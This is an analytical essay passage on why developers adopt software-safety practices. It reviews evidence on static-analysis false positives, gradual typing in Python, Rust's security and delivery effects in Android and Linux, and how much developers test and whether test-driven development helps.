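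A team can reduce false alarms by having its tool report only the clearest cases, but the tool will then usually miss more real faults. Google mostly kept to simple checks, partly because more sophisticated ones would have needed a lot of work before their warnings were reliable enough. Facebook tolerated more false warnings about security and privacy, where missing a fault could do serious harm.

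### Whether newer studies agree

Newer studies mostly agree with the older ones about what puts developers off. Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold (2024), in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, reviewed 89 papers from 2019 to 2023. More than two-thirds of the papers mentioned false positives as a problem. Poor output came next, in roughly half as many papers, followed by difficult setup, the manual effort of fixing faults, and disruption to work. These counts are weak evidence about which problem matters most, because they are counts of papers rather than developers, and papers on the same subject tend to repeat each other's complaints. Umann and Porkoláb's review of six studies of developers from 2013 to 2024 also names false positives and poor warning messages as leading causes of dissatisfaction. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*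 (2026) treats false positives as a key reason why developers distrust or avoid these tools.

Not every company follows Google's approach. In the Tencent study's data, 328 of 433 alarms were false, or 76 percent. Tencent's tools prioritize catching as many faults as possible, and its developers review every alarm by hand. Researchers who build new tools also tend to neglect the false alarms that developers complain about. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analysers for security, found 182 papers that simply counted the vulnerabilities a tool found as evidence that it could detect them. Only 43 papers reported what share of the warnings was correct, and 9 reported how often the tool raised a false alarm on sound code.

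The newer evidence on delivery is thinner. Wadhams's thesis, *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2024), describes a system that automatically added an analyser's findings to the task list that one organisation's developers already used. The developers said this made them more willing to use the tool. That is encouraging, but Google's engineers had also been willing to file bug reports in 2009, and they left most of the problems unfixed.

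In larger datasets, it can be hard to tell whether developers left a warning unaddressed because it was wrong or because of how it was delivered. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) classes every unaddressed warning as non-actionable, which is close to Google's idea of an effective false positive. But it doesn't check whether each project used a static analysis tool, so some developers may never have seen the warnings. Nearly all of Infer's nightly reports would have been non-actionable by the same standard, even though developers fixed most of the problems that the same analysis reported at code review.

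In a 2016 survey of 375 Microsoft developers, summarised by Umann and Porkoláb, false positives ranked third among the things that made analysers hard to use, while missed faults ranked near the bottom. By contrast, some respondents to a 2024 survey on security analysers, also in their review, seemed to worry more about missing a vulnerability than about false warnings. Only about a fifth of the 1,003 developers surveyed had used such a tool, and most of the users who answered further questions had never changed its settings, but those who had changed them had more often switched checks on than off. They were a small and probably unusually motivated group. Like Facebook's security engineers, they may have been willing to read more false warnings because they cared more about what the tool might find.

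## Type systems: benefits that come early and adoption in small steps

A type checker is a static analysis tool, so developers can ignore its warnings. But the type declarations it reads also make code easier to write and understand, which developers can notice within minutes. In some languages, developers can add declarations to an existing program a little at a time.

### What a type checker does

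Every value in a program has a type, such as a whole number or a piece of text. Python lets programmers leave types unstated. Here is a function that works out the price of an order, and a line that uses it:

```python
def total_price(price, quantity):
    return price * quantity

total_price("4", 3)
```

The quotation marks make the 4 a piece of text, which is how a number typed into a web form often reaches a program. In Python, multiplying text by 3 repeats it three times, so the function returns "444" instead of 12, with no error message. A programmer can guard against this by adding type hints, which are Python's optional type declarations:

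```python
def total_price(price: int, quantity: int) -> int:
    return price * quantity
```

The hints declare that both inputs and the result are whole numbers (`int`). A type checker such as mypy or Pyright compares each use of the function with its hints. Here it reports that the first input is text instead of a whole number. Python ignores the hints, so a programmer who never runs a checker still gets "444". A checker also misses mistakes that leave the types correct, such as adding the two numbers instead of multiplying them.

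Code editors use the same type hints for code completion. If a function takes an order, the editor can list everything an order contains as soon as the programmer types the order's name and a dot, which saves looking it up. The editor can also jump to the definition of an order, and a colleague can tell from the hints what the function needs without reading the rest of it.

### Converting one file at a time

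Gradual typing lets programmers add type declarations to part of a program and leave the rest unchecked. The computer scientists Jeremy Siek and Walid Taha set out the theory in 2006, and Python gained type hints in 2015. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that also works this way, became the most used language on GitHub in 2025.

Gradual typing depends on a special type, which Python calls `Any`, for values whose type nobody has declared and the checker hasn't worked out. The checker reports an error only when two types are inconsistent, and `Any` is consistent with every type. Whole numbers and text are therefore both consistent with `Any`, but not with each other. If consistency with `Any` made types consistent with each other, the checker could never report an error.

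Suppose a program has 200 files and each takes half an hour to convert. A team that had to convert them all first would spend 100 hours before learning whether types were worth the effort. With gradual typing, it can start by spending half an hour on the file that causes the most confusion. If the team dislikes the result, it can delete the hints, and the program will normally run as before. Rogers calls this trialability, and Iowa farmers had it too when they first tried hybrid corn in small plantings. A team can also try types in a large program it already has, where Meyerovich and Rabkin suggest the benefits may be easier to see.

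The safety benefit comes more slowly. If the price in the example came from a function without type hints, the checker would often treat it as `Any` and accept it, even if it was text. A team that converts one file gets code completion and clearer code there at once, but the checker will still miss many mistakes that reach that file from the rest of the program.

### What Python developers report

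Contributors from Meta, JetBrains and the wider Python community ran the Typed Python Survey in 2025. Of the 1,241 respondents, 86 percent said they used type hints always or often (Meta, 2025). The share was highest, at 93 percent, among people with five to ten years of Python experience, and lowest, at 80 percent, among those with more than ten. Some in this last group may have formed their habits before type hints existed, or may work on old programs that are hard to convert.

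Respondents liked that type hints were optional and that they could add them gradually. They also said hints made code more readable, improved completion and navigation in their editors, and caught errors early. Their complaints included missing or wrong hints in libraries, difficult advanced features, slow type checkers whose results conflicted, and long declarations that cluttered the code. Some also disliked that Python didn't enforce the hints, which made it harder to trust them or persuade colleagues to write them.

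Type checkers are at least getting faster. *ty 1.0* (Marsh, 2026), the announcement of a new checker from the toolmaker Astral, reports a median 24-fold speedup at OpenAI from switching to it.

*Python Typing Survey 2026* (Wiltz, 2026), which drew 1,794 responses, reports that the use of type hints had changed little over three years. The most common difficulty was missing type information in libraries, selected by 65 percent of those who answered the question. Among people who used hints often or always, 70 percent reported this problem, compared with 36 percent of those who used them rarely or sometimes. The less frequent users were more likely to find the type system too complex or wordy; 42 percent of them did, compared with 15 percent of the frequent users. Complexity may therefore keep people from adopting types, while gaps in libraries frustrate those who already have. But people who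 rarely use hints have less practice with them, and that alone could make the type system seem complex.

These surveys probably overstate how common type hints are, because people who like types are more likely to answer questions about them. *2024 Python Typing Survey Analysis* (2024), an interim report on the first survey, says that 91 percent of the first 730 respondents used types always or often. Meta (2024) reports a final figure of 88 percent of 1,083 respondents. The share among the later respondents must therefore have been about 80 percent, which suggests that the people keenest on types answered first. The organisers also have a stake in types. According to *2026 Python Type System and Tooling Survey is out!* (2026), the teams that supported the latest survey included the makers of several type checkers and editors.

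Some respondents also had no choice. After the interim report, a forum member pointed out that the survey didn't distinguish people who wanted to use types from people who had to. The 2025 questionnaire let respondents give an employer's expectations or a project's rules as reasons for using types. In the answers Meta published, one respondent who opposed static typing in Python and claimed never to use type hints also ticked "I am expected to write typed Python in my role".

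JetBrains' *The State of Django 2026* (2026), a survey on a broader subject, gives a lower figure. It covers developers who use Django, a popular tool for building websites in Python. Of these, 57 percent used type hints, which Python doesn't require, and another 26 percent planned to.

### How much real code has types

Researchers can avoid the problems of surveys by counting type hints in published code. *The Evolution of Type Annotations in Python* (2022) covers 9,655 projects on GitHub. In *How do third-party Python libraries use type annotations?*, Asare and Nadi (2026) examined 11,021 libraries, which are packages of code for use in other programs, and counted a function only if its result and all of its inputs had types. In *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks*, Magalhães, Petrillo and Montandon (2026) examined 152 popular libraries and counted each input, result and variable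 separately.

| What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|
| GitHub projects with any type hints, 2021 | 7% |
| Libraries with at least one fully typed function (Asare and Nadi) | 83% |
| Fully typed functions in the median library that had any (Asare and Nadi) | 20% |
| Popular libraries with at least one hint (Magalhães and colleagues) | 91% |
| Inputs, results and variables with hints in the median popular library (Magalhães and colleagues) | 14% |

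Most of the rise from 7 to 83 percent can't be growth in adoption, because the first figure covers all kinds of projects and the second covers stable libraries that people download. Libraries have more reason to use type hints, since strangers have to understand their code.

The coverage figures depend heavily on the counting method. For Flask, a tool for building websites, Asare and Nadi report 92 percent and Magalhães and colleagues report 22 percent. The lower figure includes variables inside functions, which programmers rarely annotate because a checker can usually work out their types. It also covers every Python file in the project, probably including tests, whereas Asare and Nadi analysed the package that users install.

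Even so, gradual typing makes it easy to stop partway, and most libraries that start adding types don't get very far. Asare and Nadi followed 5,014 of them over at least four releases. Coverage stayed roughly constant in 60 percent and grew steadily in 18 percent, while 4 percent largely abandoned type hints. A library with constant coverage may still be annotating some of its new code, but it isn't catching up on its old code. Median coverage was 7 percent in libraries that predated type hints and 25 percent in newer ones.

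Asare and Nadi found that 63 percent of libraries prioritized type hints on internal functions over hints on the public functions that other programs call. This is roughly what the decision rule predicts, because hints on internal functions mainly help the library's own developers, while hints on public functions help its users, who complain when they are missing. Magalhães and colleagues concluded that developers concentrate on the public side, but they inferred this because a larger share of inputs and results than of variables had hints, and they did not separate public functions from internal ones.

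Code with type hints may also fail type checking. Wilson (2022), in *Python 3 Types in the Wild*, reviews a study of 2,678 projects with type hints. Only 15 percent passed the type checker mypy. A single error was enough to fail a project, some errors were false positives, and the data are from 2019, when the tools were younger. But the researchers considered many of the errors useful, and many of the developers probably either didn't run mypy or didn't act on everything it reported.

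### How many bugs types prevent

Zheng Gao, Christian Bird and Earl Barr (2017), in *To Type or Not to Type*, estimated how many bugs a type checker would catch. They took 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects, added type declarations by hand to the code as it stood just before each fix, and ran two checkers, TypeScript and Flow. Each checker would have caught about 15 percent of the bugs, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Asare and Nadi cite a study of Python projects that also found 15 percent.

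The estimate leaves out errors that a checker catches while a programmer is still writing the code, because those never become public bugs. The 400 bugs had already got past whatever testing and review their projects used. On the other hand, Gao and colleagues knew where each bug was and could put type declarations around it, while a team that has converted a fifth of its code may have no declarations near a given bug. TypeScript's designers also chose to let some type errors through to keep the language convenient.

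Type declarations seem to make a large difference to what a checker finds. *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type* (2025) mentions a study of 40 Python bugs in which three checkers caught 14 (35 percent) with no added type hints. Asare and Nadi report that the checkers caught 29 after the researchers added hints. That is far above 15 percent, so the study must have sampled a different mix of bugs, but the before-and-after comparison uses the same 40 bugs.

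Stefan Hanenberg and colleagues ran controlled experiments on whether types help programmers. In the first, published in 2010, 49 students programmed in a language that Hanenberg had built in two versions, one with static types and one without. The students without types finished a small task faster, and there was no significant difference on a larger one. A later experiment with 33 participants compared Java, which requires types, with a related language that the participants used without types. Types helped them use unfamiliar, undocumented code and fix type errors, but didn't help them fix errors in a program's logic. Participants switched between files more often when working without types, which may be why they took longer. These were small studies of short tasks, so they can't show how types affect a team over several years.

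Comparisons of whole languages have been much less conclusive. *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub* (Baishakhi Ray, Daryl Posnett and colleagues, 2014) compared 729 projects in 17 languages. It counted a change as a bug fix if the change's description contained words such as "bug" or "fix", and adjusted for project size, age and other differences. Languages with static types had fewer bug fixes, though Ray and colleagues called the effect modest.

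In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019), Emery Berger, Celeste Hollenbeck and colleagues reanalysed the data and found serious errors. The supposed TypeScript projects included Bitcoin, whose ".ts" files contained translations of its menus. In a sample that programmers checked by hand, about a third of the supposed bug fixes weren't bug fixes. After cleaning the data and correcting for the number of comparisons, Berger and colleagues found that only 4 languages still had a significant association with bugs, down from 11, and that the effects were very small. Ray and colleagues published a rebuttal, but the original study is still weak evidence for types.

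This is consistent with the 15 percent estimate. Teams that choose different languages also write different kinds of software, and those differences, along with the mislabelled bug fixes, could easily hide a moderate effect of types.

### Why developers use types

If types prevent a modest share of bugs, much of their appeal may come from daily conveniences. When respondents to the 2024 survey rated the usefulness of several benefits, better editor support came first at 59 percent, ahead of preventing bugs at 49.8 percent and documentation at 49.2 percent. The survey had more than a thousand respondents, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The result also fits Meyerovich and Rabkin's survey, in which few professionals saw finding bugs as the main value of static types.

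The way developers use types also suggests that many don't want them mainly to catch bugs. If they did, they would presumably run a checker and fix what it found, but most of the projects with hints failed mypy. Among the Django developers who used hints, 40 percent relied on the checker in their editor, more than used any separate one, so for many of them bug detection may have come with a tool they had already chosen. Asare and Nadi also searched the records of 71 libraries for reasons to add hints and found explicit reasons in only 15. These included editor support, documentation, clearer code and satisfying a checker.

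The evidence that code completion helps is weaker. In an experiment, Lars Fischer and Stefan Hanenberg (2015) had programmers use either TypeScript or JavaScript, with or without code completion. TypeScript made them considerably faster, but completion had only a marginal effect. Adoption depends on what people believe, so developers may still adopt types because they like completion, even if the time they save may come mostly from knowing what a function expects.

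Editors can also often infer types without hints. Magalhães and colleagues removed hints one at a time and had Pyright infer the missing types from the rest of the code. It produced a type for about 88 percent of the removed hints, though not always the one the developer had written. In the study that Wilson reviews, researchers stripped the hints from whole files, and another checker failed to recover 77 percent of them. Much of the difference may come from how many other hints the checker could use. In code that already has many hints, adding one more may therefore help human readers more than it helps the editor.

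People who have yet to adopt types may also want benefits other than editor support. In the interim results of the 2024 survey, respondents who never or rarely used types mostly named documentation, faster code review and preventing bugs as the most helpful benefits, but there were at most about 70 of these respondents.

There is fairly good evidence that Python developers who use types value the daily conveniences at least as much as bug prevention. The evidence that these conveniences made them start is much weaker, because it comes mainly from people who already used types, some of whom were required to. A company could test this by giving some teams a checker that only improves code completion and others one that only shows errors, then recording which teams keep adding type hints.

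## Rust: a security decision that also sped up delivery

A Python programmer can ignore a type checker and still run the program, but the compiler for Rust, a language for fast, low-level software, rejects programs that break strict rules about memory. Programmers often need weeks to learn how to satisfy it. Google brought Rust into Android, its operating system for phones, to improve security. Google later found that changes written in Rust also got through review faster and failed less often.

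### How Rust prevents memory errors

Memory safety is a guarantee that a program cannot read or write memory it should not. If a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data, or keeps using memory it has released, it may overwrite something else, and an attacker can sometimes exploit this to take over the machine. Most popular languages prevent such errors automatically, many with a garbage collector, which finds and frees unused memory while the program runs. In C and C++, the programmer has to prevent them. *Benefits and Drawbacks of Adopting a Secure Programming Language* (Fulton, Chan et al., 2021) cites estimates that memory errors cause 60 to 70 percent of the critical vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser, Microsoft's products and other large systems.

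This C++ code contains such an error, but it compiles:

```cpp
std::vector<int> prices = {4, 7, 9};
int& first = prices[0];
prices.push_back(12);
std::cout << first;
```

The second line makes `first` a reference to the first price, so it points to the place in memory where the 4 is stored. The third line adds a price. The list usually has no room for it, so C++ copies the list to a larger piece of memory and frees the old piece. But `first` still points to the old piece, so the last line may print 4, print nonsense or crash.

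Here is the same code in Rust:

```rust
let mut prices = vec![4, 7, 9];
let first = &prices[0];
prices.push(12);
println!("{}", first);
```

Rust's compiler reports an error on the third line. In Rust, one variable owns each value, and Rust frees the value when the program leaves the part of the code where that variable exists. Other code can borrow the value through any number of references that only read it, or through a single reference that can change it, but not both at once. Here, `push` tries to change the list while the program still needs `first`, which reads it. The programmer can fix this by printing the price before adding the new one.

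Rust doesn't need a garbage collector because the compiler checks ownership before the program runs. Rust checks for some other mistakes while the program is running. For example, if a program tries to read the tenth item in a list of three, Rust stops the program instead of letting it read the wrong memory.

The ownership rules also reject some correct programs. If the C++ programmer had reserved room for ten prices in advance, the list would not have moved and `first` would have stayed valid, but Rust would still reject the equivalent code. A check that rejects correct code would not have met Google's standard for new errors in its Java compiler. One programmer in Fulton and colleagues' survey disliked "having to redesign code that you know is safe, but the compiler doesn't".

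### What unsafe blocks permit

Some necessary code can't follow the rules. A driver, the software that operates a device such as a graphics chip, may have to write to a particular memory address, and the compiler can't check whether that is safe. Rust programmers put such code in a block marked `unsafe`, where they can use raw pointers (memory addresses the compiler doesn't check), change global variables, and call functions whose safety the compiler can't verify, including functions written in C. Most of Rust's other checks still apply inside the block.

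A mistake in an unsafe block can undermine the safety of the whole program, so the guarantee depends on how carefully programmers write these blocks. Of the people Fulton and colleagues surveyed, 72 percent had used unsafe blocks, but only 28 percent said their employer had a policy for reviewing them.

### What Google measured on Android

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws accounted for less than 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with more than 70 percent in 2019. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News, so the share did not fall merely because other kinds of flaws became more common. Google achieved this by concentrating on new code rather than rewriting all of Android. In the first three quarters of 2025, its developers added slightly more lines of Rust than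 of C++, after subtracting the lines they deleted.

Google also compared how changes in the two languages fared:

- Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size.
- They spent about 25 percent less time in code review.
- Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

A rollback undoes a change that is already in the shared code. Rollbacks can hold up other teams and lead to an investigation, which may add new procedures. Vander Stoep considers the rollback result the most important of the three.

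Google sorted changes into four size classes and compared Rust with C++ within each class. Rust code does slightly more per line, so comparing changes of the same size slightly favours C++. Google also left out changes from other companies and volunteers. Most of the remaining developers were its own software engineers, and many of them wrote in both languages.

The age of the surrounding code is harder to allow for. Many C++ changes alter old components, where a change can easily break something its author didn't know about, while Rust components are mostly new. This probably explains some of the gap in rollbacks, though it is hard to say how much. Google also didn't assign languages at random, so the developers who wrote more Rust may have been more careful or more experienced. Google could reduce this second problem by comparing each developer's Rust changes with their C++ changes.

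The published charts of rollbacks and review times have no units, so outsiders can't convert the ratios into hours. A fourfold reduction in rollbacks would prevent 15 per thousand changes if Google rolled back 2 percent of medium-sized C++ changes, but only one or two if it rolled back 0.2 percent.

The review figures also leave out the time a developer spends getting the code to compile before sending it to a reviewer. In Fulton and colleagues' survey, 55 percent agreed that this took longer in Rust than in the language they knew best. Google's developers may therefore have spent some of the time saved in review before the review began. This objection applies less to rollbacks, because a faulty change in the shared code can waste many people's time.

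### How much safer the Rust code is

Vander Stoep also claims that Rust reduced the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities more than a thousandfold. Google had found one potential vulnerability of this kind in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines, which is 5,000 times as high.

The single flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a program that decodes images. Its unsafe code could write past the end of a piece of memory, and The Hacker News reports that an attacker might have been able to use this to run code on a phone remotely. Counting the flaw at all was rather cautious, because Google fixed it before any public release and Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, would have blocked an attack anyway. The allocator surrounds large pieces of memory with forbidden zones,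 and a program that tries to access one crashes before it can overwrite anything else.

A single flaw makes the rate uncertain, but that isn't the main problem with the claim. If flaws occur independently, finding one is consistent, at the 95 percent level, with an expected number as high as about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. That is still roughly 900 times lower than the historical figure.

The bigger problem is that people have searched Android's C and C++ for flaws for many years, while most of its Rust dates from 2023 or later. Programmers also wrote some of the C and C++ without today's tools for catching mistakes, so new C++ might have a lower density of flaws than the historical average. If searchers have found only a tenth of the memory-safety flaws in the Rust code, and new C++ has half the historical density, the difference would still be 250-fold. The exact multiple is therefore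 very uncertain, but only much larger corrections would make Rust's advantage small.

About 4 percent of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is unsafe code. If those lines had vulnerabilities at the same rate as the historical C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because developers review unsafe blocks more closely and isolate them behind safe code.

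These numbers may change as people search harder for vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* attributes a surge in reports about Linux to people using AI to look for bugs. Android's November 2026 updates fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*), but that total covers flaws of every kind, so it doesn't show whether Rust's advantage has lasted.

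### Security came first

Google adopted Rust for security, and Vander Stoep calls its effect on delivery "the biggest surprise". The gains took time to appear. Android developers wrote very little Rust from 2020 to 2022. Google's engineers said in a 2022 survey that Rust code was easier to review and more likely to be correct, but review times shifted strongly in Rust's favour only between 2023 and 2024. Vander Stoep suspects that the team had become better at Rust by then.

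Google didn't expect Rust to speed up delivery, so that can't be why it started using Rust. Faster delivery may well have helped Rust keep spreading, but the security results might have been enough on their own. The Android case doesn't show whether faster delivery was needed, because both benefits came at the same time.

Under the decision rule, Google had more reason to start using Rust than its engineers did, because a serious flaw in Android harms the company far more than it harms them. It is unclear how much choice those engineers had. Google introduced Rust as an alternative to C and C++, but also says it is pushing to make secure code the default.

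Engineering benefit seems to have played a larger part at Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Why Rust for safe systems programming* (2019), its security response team became interested in Rust for its safety and performance. But in an internal survey, the top reason for adopting Rust was "correctness", the hope that a program will work if it compiles. Correctness includes some security, so the two motives overlap. Still, developers who want fewer bugs of every kind expect to spend less time debugging, which suggests that engineering benefit can start adoption in some teams.

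### Learning Rust

In 2020, Fulton and colleagues interviewed 16 people, mostly senior developers, who had used Rust at work or tried to introduce it, and surveyed 178 members of online Rust forums. Ninety percent of those surveyed gave curiosity as a main reason for learning the language, and 22 percent thought it would be a useful or marketable skill. When asked what they liked about Rust, 90 percent chose memory safety and 87 percent chose performance. One interviewee said they had used Rust's safety guarantees to persuade their boss to allow it.

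The survey also asked people to compare Rust with another language they were comfortable with. The table gives some of the results.

| Survey response | Share |
|---|---|
| I am more confident that my finished code is free of bugs | 90% |
| I spend less time debugging code once it compiles | 89% |
| Rust was harder to learn than other languages | 59% |
| It takes longer to get code to compile | 55% |
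| Rust reduces total development time | 45% |

Many more people noticed a drop in debugging than noticed a shorter project, as one would expect if the compiler makes programmers deal with problems earlier. Opinions differed on how long Rust took to learn. When asked how soon they could write a working program without often resorting to unsafe blocks, 27 percent said within a week, 41 percent said between a week and a month, and 25 percent said between one and six months. One interviewee described "a near-vertical learning curve".

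This is a less attractive trade than adopting type hints, which can improve code completion the same afternoon. If an engineer loses 120 hours to learning Rust and then saves two hours a week, recovering the lost time would take 60 weeks, which is too long if the project lasts a year. Fulton and colleagues similarly point out that most of the drawbacks come early, while the benefits come later and are less certain.

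Employers worried about hiring as well as the learning curve. In the survey, 69 percent of respondents said unfamiliarity with Rust had been a concern or a reason not to adopt it at their company, 50 percent cited its difficulty, and 42 percent cited the problem of hiring people who knew it. A company with a lot of existing code also has to connect Rust to it. Of respondents who had connected Rust with C, 70 percent found it at least somewhat easy, compared with only 43 percent of those who had connected it with C++. Participants advised others to start with a small project that suited Rust and to have an expert on hand to help beginners.

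The survey probably makes Rust look better than it is. People who tried Rust and gave up are unlikely to read Rust forums, and 99 percent of respondents said they would probably or definitely use it again. Nearly half had used it only for hobbies or personal projects, where nobody was waiting for the result. The study predates coding agents that can write Rust for a beginner, so the learning curve may matter less now.

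### Government advice

In *Investing in Rust* (2024), Shane Miller writes that adoption of memory-safe languages has stalled in some fields, even though they would prevent more than half of security vulnerabilities, and argues that public policy should help. Governments have mostly offered advice. In December 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other American security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand issued *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, which urged senior executives at software companies to publish plans for eliminating memory-safety vulnerabilities from their products.

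In October 2024, CISA and the FBI called it dangerous for an existing product written in a language such as C or C++ to have no published memory-safety roadmap by January 1, 2026. They aimed this guidance particularly at software for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The revised version, CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), recommended publishing the roadmap by the end of 2025 and exempted products whose makers had announced that support would end before 2030. It also advised companies to write new product lines in memory-safe languages.

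The government guidance is voluntary, and a company could satisfy its request for a roadmap with a plan that takes many years. The guidance also doesn't explain Google's decision to use Rust, because Android already contained Rust before the agencies issued their first joint appeal. It may be more useful to an engineer who already wants to use Rust and has to persuade a manager.

### Rust in the Linux kernel

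The Linux kernel also adopted Rust for security. Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'* traces the effort to a 2019 talk in which Alex Gaynor and Geoffrey Thomas said that memory errors caused about two-thirds of the kernel's vulnerabilities. The plan was to use Rust for new drivers and other new parts while leaving mature C code alone. The kernel's developers accepted the first Rust support as an experiment that they could remove if it went badly.

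Years of fierce argument followed. A second language creates work even for people who never write it, because their changes can break code that they can't easily read. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and decides what goes into it, is less confident in Rust, so he relies on other people's solutions when changes to Rust code conflict. In February 2025 he assured developers that nobody would have to learn Rust and that they could keep working only in C.

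In December 2025 the kernel's leading maintainers agreed that the experiment had succeeded. LWN's *Leading items* reports that by then millions of Android devices were running kernels that contained Rust, and that the amount of Rust in the kernel had grown fivefold in a year. The project had also attracted new developers and maintainers, one of its aims. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, said that drivers written in Rust were proving far safer than those written in C.

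Days later Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2025), announced the first officially catalogued vulnerability in the kernel's Rust code. It came from unsafe code in Binder, an Android driver, and could crash the system but apparently not let an attacker take it over. He pointed out that the kernel had received 159 catalogue entries for C code on the same day. That comparison is weak evidence about the two languages, because the kernel had about 34 million lines of C in April 2025 and only 25,000 lines of Rust. Even if the Rust had grown to 150,000 lines by December, there would have been more than 200 times as much C. Kroah-Hartman's judgement from his experience with drivers is better evidence, though it is not a measurement.

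Rust still has a limited place in Linux. In the patch that ended the experiment, Ojeda (2025), who leads the Rust project in the kernel, warned that Rust didn't yet work with every type of processor, compiler and configuration. Rust's developers are adapting the language to the kernel's needs. The Rust Foundation's *Rust Program Manager Updates* (2026) reports thirteen planned improvements for Linux, where two years earlier there was one, and says that work on most is under way.

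Some maintainers may soon make Rust compulsory for certain work. Dave Airlie, who oversees the Linux kernel's graphics code, said in December 2025 that his group was "about a year away" from refusing new drivers written in C and requiring Rust instead. Developers could still maintain the existing C drivers.

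## Testing: what developers believe about its benefit and what is measured

Testing means running a program to check that it does what it should, whereas type checkers and Rust's compiler check for faults without running it. Developers often have firm views on how much they test and how much testing helps, and researchers have compared some of those views with records of what developers did.

### Tests and how to test them

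Here is a unit test for the earlier Python function that multiplies a price by a quantity:

```python
def test_total_price():
    assert total_price(2, 2) == 4
```

The test fails if the statement after `assert` is false. If the function added the two numbers instead of multiplying them, this test would still pass, because 2 + 2 is also 4. A test that checked whether `total_price(4, 3)` equals 12 would fail, because the faulty function would return 7.

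Both tests run every line of the function, so both have full code coverage (the share of a program's lines that its tests run). Coverage shows which code the tests reach, but not whether they would detect a fault there or how much each line matters to users. Chang (2009), in *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, reports that researchers at Microsoft found coverage was not the best guide to failures after release, which didn't surprise the company's developers.

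Mutation testing is a more demanding check. A tool plants small faults in the program, such as changing `*` to `+`, and runs the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. If every test still passes, the mutant has survived, which usually means a test is weak or missing.

Two other practices concern when developers test. In continuous integration, a server builds the program and runs its tests whenever someone submits a change. In test-driven development, a programmer first writes a failing test, writes just enough code to make it pass, and then tidies the code before starting the next small feature.

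### How much developers test

Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019), in *Developer Testing in the IDE*, recorded how 2,443 developers worked in four code editors over two and a half years. Most of the developers installed a plugin called WatchDog, which prompted them to estimate how they would divide their time between tests and the rest of the code. On average, they estimated that they would spend 49 percent of their time on tests, but the measured figure was 28 percent.

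Many developers did no testing in the editor. Beller and colleagues saw someone read, change or run a test in only 43 percent of the projects. Even in projects with tests that the editor could run, developers ran one in only 8 percent of their working sessions. In the sessions where they did run tests, they ran them 15 times on average. The researchers suspect that developers often think a change is too simple to break anything. Waiting time probably doesn't explain why developers tested in so few sessions, because half of all test runs finished within half a second, and developers didn't run quick tests more often than slow ones.

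Test-driven development was even rarer. Only 43 developers, or 1.7 percent, ever followed its steps strictly, and only one did so for more than a fifth of their work. Among developers who had contributed a lot of data, the share who ever did so was 6 percent. Developers said they used test-driven development in 574 projects, but the recordings showed it in only 47 of them. Some may have meant something looser by the term, but even a more lenient version of the researchers' definition matched only 5.6 percent of developers.

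The recordings miss tests that developers run outside the editor, so they understate how often people run tests. This affects the 28 percent figure less, because developers usually write their tests in the editor even if a server runs them. Developers' estimates may also be too high because WatchDog's slider started at 50 percent. They had to move it before continuing, but many may not have moved it far. On the other hand, people who install a plugin about testing probably care about testing more than most, so the average developer may well spend less than 28 percent of their time on it.

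These developers overestimated part of c, the cost of the practice in the decision rule. Someone who thinks tests already take half their time may be reluctant to write more. Surveys of other safety practices, including those on security tools and type hints, may also be inaccurate because they rely on what developers say they do.

### Whether writing tests first reduces bugs

The best-known evidence for test-driven development comes from four teams that used it, three at Microsoft and one at IBM. Nachi Nagappan and colleagues compared each with a similar team that didn't use it, and published the results in 2008. The teams using test-driven development had 39 percent fewer defects per line of code at IBM, 62 percent fewer in Windows, 76 percent fewer at MSN and 91 percent fewer in Visual Studio (Kelly 2010).

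These differences are large, but initial development took longer. InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009) reports that managers estimated the increase at 15 to 35 percent, though the teams agreed that lower maintenance costs made up for it. Nagappan told Chang that on a year-long project, 35 percent means another four months, "which is huge". The extra work comes before release, when deadlines are tightest, while the savings come later and may go to whoever maintains the program.

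Nagappan and colleagues didn't assign teams to test-driven development at random. The teams that adopted it may have been more skilled or careful, in which case they would have had fewer defects anyway.

Experiments have mostly failed to find a benefit from writing tests first. In *Conformance Factor in Test-driven Development*, Fucci, Turhan and Oivo randomly assigned students to write tests either before or after their code, and gave them three hours to write a bowling scorekeeping program. Of the 41 students, 34 produced usable programs. The average quality score was 87 out of 100 for the test-first group and 90 for the other group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A rough 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 7 points worse with test-driven development to 2 points better. This makes a large benefit unlikely, at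 least for beginners on a small task.

*A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar result from a much larger project, with 12 experiments and 411 participants at eight universities and four companies. Participants produced slightly better code when they wrote the tests after the code, but this difference wasn't significant either. Test-driven development seemed to hurt professionals' results more than students'.

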